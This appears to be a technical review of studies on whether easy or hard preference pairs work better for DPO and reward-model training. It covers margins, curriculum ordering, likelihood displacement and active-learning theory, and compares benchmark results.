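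The explicit margin is $r_\Delta$. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ counts how many tokens must change to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The reward model's average margins in this study were below 0.05. At that size, the score's numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the margin, so in practice the score is proportional to the explicit margin divided by the distance. If one pair has half the margin of another but a third of the distance, it scores about 50% higher.

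The pruning theory suggests why this could help, since an example's irrelevant components mislead a student with little data. The perceptron's inputs all have nearly the same length, so dividing the margin by length would not change their ranking. Preference pairs vary much more, and a wide margin may come with many differences in style unrelated to quality. But edit distance measures those differences only crudely.

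Across many training sets, Huang and Goyal found a correlation of 0.59 between a set's average DCRM and the improvement in length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.43 for the explicit margin alone. They then used DCRM to construct new pairs, rather than prune existing ones, by choosing two of each prompt's five responses. Compared with pairing the best and worst responses, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 22.8% to 24.8% when the responses came from the model itself, and from 19.4% to 21.7% when they came from a Mistral model. For Llama 2 with its own responses, the win rate barely changed.

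Without the margin, the formula chooses the two most similar responses. Training on those pairs gave Llama 2 a win rate of 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full formula and 12.6% before training. Removing edit distance instead of the margin raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard result. The explicit margin is clearly the essential part of the score. A pair of similarly worded responses is useful if one is still clearly better, so DCRM refines the case for easy pairs.

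### How much of the conflict remains

The advice to keep pairs with large explicit margins can be compatible with the advice to keep pairs with small implicit margins, because the two margins measure different things. A pair can be easy for a reward model and still unlearned by the language model, and Huang and colleagues found that selecting for either property helped. Different definitions of the implicit margin may also explain why near-zero margins did badly for Deng and colleagues but small ones did well for Huang and colleagues. Deng and colleagues measured how far a little DPO had shifted a small model, while Huang and colleagues measured which response a model gave a higher probability before any preference training.

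But some studies that use the same kind of margin still disagree. Deng and colleagues disagree with Qi and colleagues, for example, though both ranked UltraFeedback pairs by signed implicit margins from models that had some DPO training. Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs the same way and discarded both extremes. Differences in the scorers' training or in the share of pairs kept might matter, but neither changes the definition of a hard pair.

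The disagreement over explicit margins is similar. Zou and colleagues favour rejected responses that score close to the chosen one, while Wibisono and colleagues found that wide gaps work better. Both measure the gap with a reward model's scores, so they disagree about the same quantity.

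## Whether hard pairs are beyond the model or badly used

Zou et al. and Wibisono et al. define difficulty by the same explicit margin but reach different conclusions, so the definition can't explain their disagreement. The pruning theory suggests that the amount of data does. But experiments on preference pairs also differ in the model, the order of the pairs and the loss. A model may be too weak to learn from hard pairs, the pairs may come too early in training, or DPO may be a poor way to use them.

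### The order in which models learn pairs

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, ICML 2025) makes the fullest case that some pairs exceed a given model's capacity. It argues that training on these pairs does harm even when their labels are correct.

The paper first measures difficulty by a pair's learned step, the point in training after which the model reliably separates the two responses:

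$$\text{LS}=\min\big\{t_0 : m_{\theta_t}>0.4 \text{ for all } t>t_0\big\},$$

where $m_{\theta_t}$ is the implicit margin after $t$ updates. Gao and colleagues computed it only for pairs outside the training set, so it does not depend on when the model happened to see a pair. They followed 300 UltraFeedback pairs through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time.

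Checking every pair after every update takes a lot of compute, so *Easy or Hard Preference Pairs* replaces the learned step with a score that takes less, the validation loss. It splits the pool in half, trains a model with DPO on each half, and scores each half with the model trained on the other. It does this for three different splits and averages each pair's three scores. For each of the four models, the correlation between this average and the average learned step was 0.92 or 0.93.

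Both scores depend on the signed implicit margin, so the pairs with the highest validation loss are those where the scoring model prefers the rejected response. If the scoring models contradicted 20 to 30% of the labels, as Djuhera and colleagues' reward model did on most of its datasets, such pairs would make up between half and three quarters of the "hardest" 40%. The consistent order of learning doesn't show that the labels are right, because a wrong label contradicts what every model learns from the rest of the data, and so every model will learn it late.

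### Leaving out the hardest half

The main experiment used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2) and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the cleaner Argilla-7k, which has about 7,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained each model for one pass in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from lowest to highest validation loss, and on only the easiest pairs in random order. The easiest pairs were 50% of UltraFeedback and 60% of Argilla-7k.

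All four models did better on both datasets when trained on the easier pairs. Performance fell when the sorted runs reached the high-loss pairs, lowering the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4% on average. The comparison is fairly strict, because the other runs reused the learning rate tuned for the random-order runs. But the judge was a reward model, so its preferences may have overlapped with those in the labels.

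Their final method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, ordered from easy to hard. The table compares it with ordinary DPO. GPT-4 Turbo judged the first three measures, and the last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 30.4% |
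| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% | 48.8% |

The gains in chat are among the largest from any selection rule, but they probably overstate the effect of selection. The win rates for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper, so the two methods may differ in other training settings.

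Mathematics scores fell on all four models, and Mistral's fell by more than half. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. Mathematics problems are common among the high-loss pairs, so the rule removes many of them, and the trained Mistral often gave the right answer in a chatty style that the automatic grader rejected. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back to 28.6%. A rule that selects pairs only by difficulty can therefore change the mixture of tasks, and a chat benchmark will not show the resulting loss in mathematics.

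### Testing for wrong labels

If the harmful pairs are mislabelled, the capacity explanation is unnecessary. To test for mislabelling, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the 40% of Argilla-7k pairs with the highest validation loss and trained Mistral again. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so the researchers concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause.

The test can rule out only that most of the labels were wrong. If half the labels in a group are wrong, reversing them all leaves half wrong. The error rate may also vary within the group. Suppose 80% of labels are wrong in the hardest tenth of the pool and 20% in the next three tenths. Then reversing all the group's labels raises the share that are wrong from 35% to 65%, even though most labels in the hardest tenth needed correcting.

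In a second, more informative test, Gao and colleagues used a reward model to find individual labels in UltraFeedback that looked wrong, and reversed only those. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. Correcting the errors that a reward model can detect is evidently not enough. But this method misses any errors that the reward model shares with the original labels, and it can't fix near-ties, which may have no right label.

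They also checked two other explanations on Mistral and Argilla-7k. Mixing random pairs into every batch of a sorted run did not help, so the model was probably not forgetting the easy pairs as it moved on to the hard ones. Changing the learning rate did not prevent the decline either.

Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that limited model capacity and wrong labels both play a part, at different points in the difficulty ranking. About 60% of the way up, where performance begins to fall, the labels look right but the tasks require skill. One pair asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. At the top, they describe some labels as likely wrong. For example, one prompt asks the model to punctuate a travel headline. The rejected response does so, while the chosen one adds a long description of the coast.

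The examples also suggest that easy and hard pairs can favor opposite styles. In the three easiest pairs, the chosen response is plain and the rejected one gushes and giggles. In one of the hardest pairs, the chosen response gushes and the rejected one is the single word "Yes." Such a pair will be difficult for a model that has learned from most of the data to avoid gushing, whatever the model's capacity.

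### Larger models or better ones

The strongest evidence that hard pairs are beyond the model's capacity comes from varying model size. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-7k, ten times each, going from easy pairs to hard ones. They then fitted a curve of win rate against the share of pairs used. The best share was 64% (about 4,500 pairs) for the smallest model, 71% (about 5,000) for the middle one and 81% (about 5,700) for the largest.

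Wrong labels alone would not explain this, because the dataset was the same each time. The result fits Wibisono and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit from hard pairs sooner, perhaps because pretraining has already taught them more of what easy pairs would teach. But the points on each curve may be checkpoints from a single sorted run, as in the main experiment. If so, a model that has seen 81% of the pairs has also trained for longer than one that has seen 64%, and the peak might partly reflect how much training each model can take before its performance drops.

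This experiment never discards the easy pairs. The best set for the 14-billion-parameter model includes all or nearly all of the best set for the smallest model, plus harder pairs. The experiment therefore shows that larger models can use more hard pairs, but it doesn't show that they would do better with hard pairs alone.

Small models can identify only some of the pairs that a larger one should avoid. A 7-billion-parameter model gained moderately when 3-billion-parameter models ordered the pairs, but gained more when it ordered them itself. This result supports using small models as scorers less strongly than Deng and colleagues' finding that implicit margins from small models agreed closely.

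A model's size may also matter less than its ability. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared two models of the same size, each trained on its own responses. They sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a pair. They measured the difficulty of the prompt, rather than the pair, by the average reward of ten responses.

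They then trained each model on the hardest quarter of the prompts, and separately on random samples of the same size from the rest. For Tulu-3-8B, which had only supervised fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate was 24.2% with the hard prompts and 29.5% with the others. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which performed better before this training, the rates were 34.3% and 34.8%. The gap shrank from 5.3 points to 0.5 even though both models have 8 billion parameters, so "capacity" in this debate seems to mean how much a model can already do.

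### Easy pairs first

If hard pairs are too difficult at the start of training, a developer could postpone them instead of discarding them. Training from easy examples to hard ones is called curriculum learning. A curriculum has a score that ranks the examples, a pacing function that sets how many are available at each step, and an order that determines whether the easiest or hardest are added first.

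Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether the order of training examples matters. They combined easy-first, hard-first and random orders with 180 pacing functions, which set how quickly the pool of training examples grows. With full training on standard datasets, no curriculum beat ordinary training by a significant amount. Random order with a growing pool did as well as easy-first, so the difficulty score contributed nothing.

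Easy-first helped under two conditions, one of which was short training. The standard run made 100 passes through the data. Starting with easy images improved accuracy when training was cut to 5 passes, and improved it more with a single pass. Wu and colleagues meant these runs to imitate very large datasets, where a model sees each example only once. The short runs lacked training time, whereas the student in the pruning theory trains until it has learned everything it can, so the result doesn't contradict that theory's seemingly opposite advice for large datasets.

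The other condition was label noise. When they randomized 20 to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a small-image dataset with a hundred classes, easy-first won by a large margin at every noise level. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best pacing functions left out the noisy images throughout training, so the benefit came from excluding those images rather than from ordering.

Preference training usually meets both conditions, with noisy labels and a single pass over the data, so easy-first should have a good chance of working. *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to try it with DPO, and it reported large gains. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so the method, Curri-DPO, paired the best response with the worst, then with the third best, and finally with the second best. The explicit margin,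 based on GPT-4's scores, gets smaller with each pair.

The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 prompts. MT-Bench is a set of two-part questions, and GPT-4 grades the model's answers from 1 to 10. The other columns are win rates against the same model before DPO.

| Pairs used for training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 7.08 | 93.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
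| Best and third | 7.14 | 88.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| Best and second | 6.84 | 88.1% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| All three, shuffled | 6.91 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| All three, easy first, one run | 7.04 | 74.6% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| All three, easy first, three rounds | 6.94 | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Same, with a new reference model each round | 7.43 | 90.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

In a single run, putting the easy pairs first gave lower win rates than shuffling on all three sets of questions. Splitting the training into rounds raised these win rates by 6 to 10 points. Replacing the reference model after each round with the model just trained raised them by about 5 more points and also gave the best MT-Bench score. The replacement resets every implicit margin to zero, so DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 again. It also lets the model move further from where it began. Pattnaik and colleagues did not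 try new reference models with shuffled pairs, so these results can't establish how much the order contributed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) keeps the staged reference models but ranks all pairs on a single scale that depends on the model, instead of within each prompt.

The first three rows are more useful for the dispute over easy and hard pairs. Every prompt has the same chosen response in all three sets, and only the rejected one changes. The narrowest gap still gave the worst result on all four measures, both here and in a second experiment with human ratings. Better chosen responses, a possible advantage of easy pairs, therefore cannot explain this result. The widest gap was no better than the middle one overall, which fits the earlier evidence against extreme rejected responses.

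Two later experiments provide little evidence that training on easy data first helps on its own. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, a sorted run did about as well as a shuffled run on the easy pairs until the sorted run reached the hard ones. They attribute most of the benefit to excluding the hard pairs. In the self-play study, Xiao and colleagues' Tulu model had a length-controlled win rate of 33.8% when trained on easy prompts first and 34.4% when trained in random order.

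### When the hardest prompts add nothing

In the self-play study by Xiao and colleagues, leaving out the hardest quarter of prompts did slightly improve both models tested, Tulu and Mistral. Leaving out the hardest 30% raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate from 34.4% to 36.9%, while leaving out a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. Mistral did best without the hardest half, and its win rate rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. These gains are likely to be somewhat inflated, because AlpacaEval 2 was used both to choose how many prompts to remove and to measure the result. On Arena-Hard, the gains were only about half a point.

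Improving the chosen responses did not raise the win rate for hard prompts. When Xiao and colleagues chose the best of 20 samples instead of 5 for the hardest fifth of prompts, the win rate fell slightly, to 33.6%. Taking the chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter model made no difference for the hardest fifth and lowered the win rate to 26.1% for the hardest two fifths. They infer that the model's capacity is the limit. But responses from another model also differ in style, and the model trained with DPO may have learned that style instead of the quality.

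The average reward is an awkward measure of difficulty because nothing in a reward model's training makes scores comparable between prompts. The model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt would not change its loss. Still, the scores seem to carry some shared information, since two different reward models ranked the prompts similarly. The hardest quarters for Tulu and Llama also shared over 9,000 prompts, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

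These results appear to contradict *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, which found that training on the hardest problems worked best for GRPO. But GRPO learned only from problems that the model solved sometimes but not always. Here every prompt produces a pair, because one of the five responses always has the highest score, even if all five are bad.

### When both responses become less probable

DPO itself may be the problem. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so the loss can fall even as both responses become less likely. Suppose both start at a log-probability of −10, and training moves the chosen response to −12 and the rejected one to −16. The implicit margin has grown by $4\beta$, as intended, but the chosen response is now about a seventh as probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in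 the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement, because the lost probability must go to other responses.

Preference training can shift probability to very bad answers. Researchers trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply.

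A toy version shows how. A model gives each word a score by multiplying its own internal state by a vector for that word, and the scores determine the probabilities. Suppose the vectors have a single entry: −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, which is +0.5. The scores then change by

$$\text{No: } -0.5,\qquad \text{Never: } -0.75,\qquad \text{Yes: } +0.5.$$

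The probability of "No" has risen relative to "Never", so the loss falls, but "Yes" has risen relative to both. This happens because "No" and "Never" are so alike that the difference between them points away from both. If the model started with probabilities of 80% for "No" and 10% for each of the others, "No" becomes less probable.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

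$$\text{CHES}=\mathbf{s}^{+}\cdot\mathbf{s}^{-}-\|\mathbf{s}^{+}\|^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{s}^{+}$ is the sum of the model's internal states over the chosen response, and $\mathbf{s}^{-}$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and such pairs contributed most to displacement. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

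Earlier researchers blamed displacement partly on limited model capacity, but it also occurs when a model has only one prompt and a one-word answer to learn. This weakens the argument from capacity, because a pair can do harm without being too difficult for the model.

But CHES measures how similar two responses' internal representations are, and responses can be similar in that way without being close in quality, or the reverse. Displacement can explain why hard pairs do badly only if responses of similar quality also tend to have similar internal representations.

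### Supervised fine-tuning on hard pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that hard pairs fail under DPO because of displacement, and that another loss can make use of them. They define difficulty by the explicit margin between UltraFeedback's original scores. This margin is never negative because the same scores determined the labels. Their hard pairs are therefore near-ties by those scores, whereas those of Gao and colleagues include many reversed pairs.

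They first split UltraFeedback into three bands by this margin and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each. Both AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell as the margin narrowed. This supports using easy pairs at that training size, but doesn't show what would happen with more pairs in each band.

Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from easy to hard and applies DPO to all but the hardest 7,387, which have margins below 0.5. For those, it switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. This avoids lowering the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

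| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning below a margin of 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Below 1 (about 18,700 pairs) | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Below 1.5 (about 30,700 pairs) | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Hardest tenth swapped with the next tenth | 8.7% | 30.3% |
| Difficulty by a reward model's margin | 7.1% | 28.0% |

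MixDPO beat DPO by 5 points after correcting for length. It also helped on Mistral, on Argilla-7k, and on an already post-trained Llama, where it scored 29.5% to DPO's 19.5%. But it lowered Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%.

The gain is fragile. Extending fine-tuning from roughly the hardest tenth of the pairs to include the next-hardest ones brought the length-controlled win rate below that of plain DPO. Swapping the hardest tenth with the next tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and fine-tuning used slightly easier ones, also brought it below plain DPO. Pang and colleagues present the swap as a test of robustness to noisy scores, since the result stayed close to the baselines. But misplacing a tenth of the data was enough to remove the whole length-controlled gain over DPO.

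Even the successful version does not show that hard pairs are useful as pairs, because MixDPO uses supervised fine-tuning on them and so learns only from their chosen responses. When two responses are nearly equal, fine-tuning on the rejected one might have worked as well. Pang and colleagues report that the fine-tuning stage mainly improved the length-controlled win rate and left the raw one about the same, which suggests that it made the answers shorter. Holding out some easy pairs, running DPO on all the rest, and then fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the held-out pairs would show whether hard pairs are especially useful for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on every chosen response without DPO gave a length-controlled win rate of only 0.3%.

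Displacement may not be why DPO struggles with these pairs. Using a general-purpose embedding model, Pang and colleagues found that responses with similar scores tended to be further apart in meaning than responses with very different scores. They suspect the embedding model is at fault, and CHES uses the trained model's own states instead, but the result doesn't support the idea that responses of similar quality are near-duplicates. They also tried several remedies for displacement on UltraFeedback, and all did worse than plain DPO. Removing the tenth of pairs with the highest CHES scores gave 8.1%, removing half gave 6.2%, and three modified losses gave between 4.3% and 4.6%.

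Some of these baselines may have been poorly tuned. Selective DPO scored only 3.3% on the post-trained Llama, far below ordinary DPO, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. On the basic Llama, it nearly doubled the raw win rate but did not improve the length-corrected one, whereas Gao and colleagues had reported gains on both. The judge and training settings differed, so this is not an exact replication, but it casts doubt on whether leaving out high-loss pairs reliably does more than make answers longer.

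### What each explanation predicts for a larger pool

Any of these explanations can account for hard pairs doing badly in a single experiment, but they imply different results when the pool grows and the model stays the same.

| Deciding factor | Prediction as the pool grows |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | Hard pairs gain on easy ones and eventually overtake them |
| The model's ability | The best cutoff stays at the same difficulty, so the best share stays the same |
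| Training order | Keeping every pair is best, with the easy ones first |
| The loss | Hard pairs stay harmful under DPO but can help under another loss |

If ability sets a fixed limit on how hard a pair the model can use, a 3-billion-parameter model that does best with the easiest 64% of 7,000 pairs should also do best with the easiest 64% of 70,000 similar pairs. The pruning theory instead predicts that once the pool is large enough, the developer should discard the easy pairs. In a softer version of the ability explanation, training on more easy pairs may improve the model enough for it to use harder ones. The cutoff would then rise with the pool, but the easy pairs would still be worth keeping.

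Gao and colleagues kept the easiest 60% of a dataset of about 7,000 pairs and the easiest 50% of one almost nine times as large. The share did not rise with the size of the dataset, which is slight evidence against the pruning theory. But the comparison is rough, because the larger dataset, UltraFeedback, also has more wrong labels, which would lower the best share regardless of size.

If training order is the explanation, the effect of a larger pool is harder to predict, because a larger pool usually brings more training as well. If a developer makes one pass over the available data, ten times as many pairs means ten times as many updates. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of easy-first ordering faded as training lengthened, so it should fade here too unless label noise sustains it. If the number of updates stays fixed, the benefit should persist however large the pool becomes.

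A larger pool would not fix likelihood displacement, which arises from individual pairs and can appear with a single prompt. But displacement cannot be the whole reason that hard pairs do badly, because Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs were better for reward models too. A reward model scores responses instead of dividing probability among them, so displacement cannot occur in it.

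## What happens when the amount of preference data is varied

Only an experiment in which the pool grows can separate these explanations. Most studies that vary the amount of preference data instead take one pool and keep 5%, 10% or 50% of it by a single rule. Each cut changes both the number and the kind of pairs, so if the smaller set does worse, either change could be the reason. With very mild pruning, the rules barely differ, since the easiest 80% and the hardest 80% of a pool share three quarters of their pairs. And if the whole pool is too small for hard pairs to outperform easy ones, cutting it can't show that they would do so in a larger pool.

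A direct test would be to draw random pools of, say, 3,000, 12,000, 48,000 and 192,000 pairs from one source, then train separate models on the easiest quarter, the hardest quarter and a random quarter of each pool. The same scorer should be used throughout, and each model should be trained until it stops improving. The pruning theory predicts that the easiest quarter will give the best results when the pool is small, and the hardest quarter will once the pool is large enough.

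### The reversal in active learning

Researchers have seen a similar reversal in image classification. In active learning, a developer with a limited budget for labels chooses which unlabelled examples to label. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) found that typical examples work best when the budget is small and unusual ones work best when it is large.

Their theory divides the inputs into an easy region, which contains a share $p$ of the data, and a hard region, which contains the rest. A separate learner handles each region. If the easy region gets $m_1$ labels and the hard one gets $m_2$, the total error is

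$$p\,E(m_1)+(1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2).$$

The function $E$ gives the error after a number of labels, and a small $\alpha$ means that labels in the hard region reduce the error slowly. Suppose that the developer starts from $m$ labels spread in proportion to the data. Moving a few labels from the hard region to the easy one lowers the total error if

$$p\,\big|E'(pm)\big|>\alpha(1-p)\,\big|E'\big(\alpha(1-p)m\big)\big|,$$

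where $E'$ is the slope of the error curve. In one of the paper's examples, $E(m)=e^{-m}$, $p=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The condition then becomes $e^{-0.78m}>0.025$, which holds until $m$ reaches 4.7 in the example's arbitrary units. Beyond that point the easy region is nearly learned, and extra labels do more good in the hard one.

Hacohen and colleagues prove that the preference switches exactly once if the error falls exponentially. Test error in deep learning usually falls more slowly, as a power of the amount of data, but their conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the preference can still switch. In the same example with $E(m)=1/(1+m)$, it switches at about 7.9. Making the hard region ten times harder, with $\alpha=0.01$, delays the switch to 25.

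The theory also assumes that enough labels reduce the error in both regions to zero, which is doubtful for preference pairs. If people disagree about a class of close calls for reasons the model cannot detect, some of the error there is permanent, and additional labels stop helping sooner.

Hacohen and colleagues applied the theory to small budgets with a method called TypiClust. It learns features from the unlabelled images, groups the images into clusters, and selects the image in the densest part of each cluster for labelling. With 10 labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen this way, a classifier that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. Methods that choose the images the classifier is least certain about did no better than random selection at such small budgets, but they outperformed TypiClust when labels were plentiful.

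Hacohen and colleagues found that choosing uncertain images gave poor results at small budgets even when a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 scored the uncertainty. The images themselves were therefore a poor choice, and the problem was not only that a network trained on ten labeled images cannot tell which images are uncertain.

A typical image resembles many others, whereas an easy preference pair has a wide gap between its two responses, so a pair can be typical without being easy, and vice versa. Hacohen and colleagues also found that variety mattered. When they took the most typical images without clustering them first, the advantage largely disappeared because the chosen images were near-copies of each other. A developer who keeps only the pairs with the largest margins could have the same problem if one kind of prompt produces most of them.

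### Finding the switch from the data

The theory does not tell a developer whether a given budget is small or large. Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, address this by working out the best share $q$ of labels to spend on the easy region at each budget $B$. The best share satisfies

$$\frac{E'(qB)}{E'\big(\alpha(1-q)B\big)}=\frac{\alpha(1-p)}{p}.$$

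In the paper's example, the two regions are equally large, $\alpha=0.05$ and $E(x)=e^{-0.1x}$. Solving for $q$ shows that all the labels should go to the easy region up to a budget of about 30 labels. With 63 labels, each region should get half, so selection has no benefit over random sampling. With 200 labels, only 19% should go to the easy region. The best overall mixture therefore changes gradually, but a developer who buys labels in small batches can come close to it by spending each batch entirely on one region and switching when the budget passes the break-even point.

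They confirmed the pattern with groups of 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using TypiClust for small budgets and an uncertainty-based method for large ones. A mixture worked best only over a fairly narrow range of budgets. Their practical method, SelectAL, approximates the comparison of slopes with trained networks and uses the result to pick a selection method, so nobody has to know the break-even point beforehand.

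A developer of preference data could try something similar by training three models on the current dataset, one without its easiest tenth, one without its hardest tenth and one without a random tenth. If removing the easiest tenth hurt performance most, the developer should favour easy pairs when buying more data. This test would not require estimating the number of parameters, which is what makes the perceptron theory so hard to apply.

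### Small selected sets against large ones

The best-known experiments that vary the amount of preference data compare selected pairs with a larger unselected set. Deng and colleagues used BeeS, their rule for keeping pairs with large explicit and implicit margins, to choose subsets of Llama-UltraFeedback, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. With $\beta$ lowered to 0.01, training on 3,000 pairs gave about the same performance as training on the full dataset, which is 20 times larger.

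The low $\beta$ matters here because it keeps easy pairs useful for longer. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 30 more than that of the rejected one. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the implicit margin is 3, and DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.05. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, the margin is 0.3 and the weight is still 0.43. A low $\beta$ therefore weakens the main argument for replacing easy pairs with hard ones, which is that the model soon stops learning from the easy ones. But the same low $\beta$ produced chaotic text in some of Deng and colleagues' other runs.

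Huang and colleagues report a similar result on a larger scale. They trained Gemma-2-9B on 30,000 pairs with high alignment potential, which is the explicit margin minus the implicit one. This model beat one trained on all of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts by 2.3 points in length-controlled win rate and by 3.4 points on Arena-Hard. However, Huang and colleagues selected the 30,000 pairs from a pool built from 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts and new prompts written by a language model, so some of the gain may come from the new prompts rather than from selection.

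In a smaller experiment, they started with 10,000 pairs and added another 10,000 in three different ways. The table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which show how much of the improvement can come from quantity alone.

| Training pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 | 29.8% | 28.5% | 54.0% | 56.9% |
| Plus 10,000 unselected from UltraFeedback | 42.7% | 35.8% | 62.6% | 66.4% |
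| Plus 10,000 with new prompts, largest explicit margins | 40.0% | 41.1% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Plus 10,000 with new prompts, highest alignment potential | 42.8% | 43.8% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

Adding unselected pairs raised the win rate by 7 to 13 points. Choosing the added pairs by alignment potential gave a clear further gain only for Llama with SimPO, and the difference in the other columns was at most 1.3 points. This suggests that models trained on 10,000 pairs could still improve substantially with more data, even with unselected pairs.

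None of these sweeps includes the pairs that the score ranks lowest. The sweeps show that a few thousand well-chosen pairs can replace many thousands of ordinary ones, and this result is compatible with every explanation of why easy pairs do well.

### Wide and narrow gaps at up to 60,000 prompts

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 language models answer each UltraFeedback prompt, then compared rules for choosing which two of the 30 responses to label. The judge, a large Qwen model, scored responses from 1 to 5. Every rule used the same prompts and produced one pair per prompt, so the datasets differed only in the responses chosen.

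This design is closer to the theory than it may look. Each prompt's 30 responses make 435 possible pairs, so 60,000 prompts offer about 26 million. Unlike shrinking a fixed pool, adding prompts increases the number of possible pairs while the fraction kept stays at 1 in 435.

Some of the rules select pairs with wide gaps. DRTS pairs a response that is probably among the best with one that is probably among the worst, and DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the largest plausible difference. Both use a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty and learns from each new batch of labels. DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option through pairwise comparisons. They tend to select two excellent responses with a narrow gap between them.

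The table gives the average gap in the judge's score between the chosen and rejected responses, and the gain in percentage points over an 8-billion-parameter starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks: GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2, a test of following precise instructions, and a test of truthfulness. The last column is for reward models on RewardBench 2.

| Rule for choosing the two responses | Average gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
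|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model and a tiny one | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |

Under DPO, every rule with a wide average gap beat random selection, and every rule with a narrow one did worse. These differences exceed the 0.8 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant on this measure. The wide-gap rules still beat random selection, DTS and MaxMinLCB if we leave out AlpacaEval 2, where their advantage was greatest. The quality of the chosen responses can't explain this advantage, because those in the DTS set had a higher average score (4.86) than those in the DRTS set (4.75).

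For reward models, performance is less closely related to the gap. Random pairs did well, and the most uncertain comparisons did about as well. Pairs from two fixed Qwen models did far worse than any others, despite their fairly wide gap. Melikidze and colleagues infer that variety matters more than the size of the gap for reward modelling.

Increasing the amount of data did not reverse the ranking of the selection rules under DPO. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two wide-gap rules outperformed models trained on 60,000 random or narrow-gap pairs. If hard pairs become the better choice for DPO in this setting, they do so only beyond 60,000 pairs.

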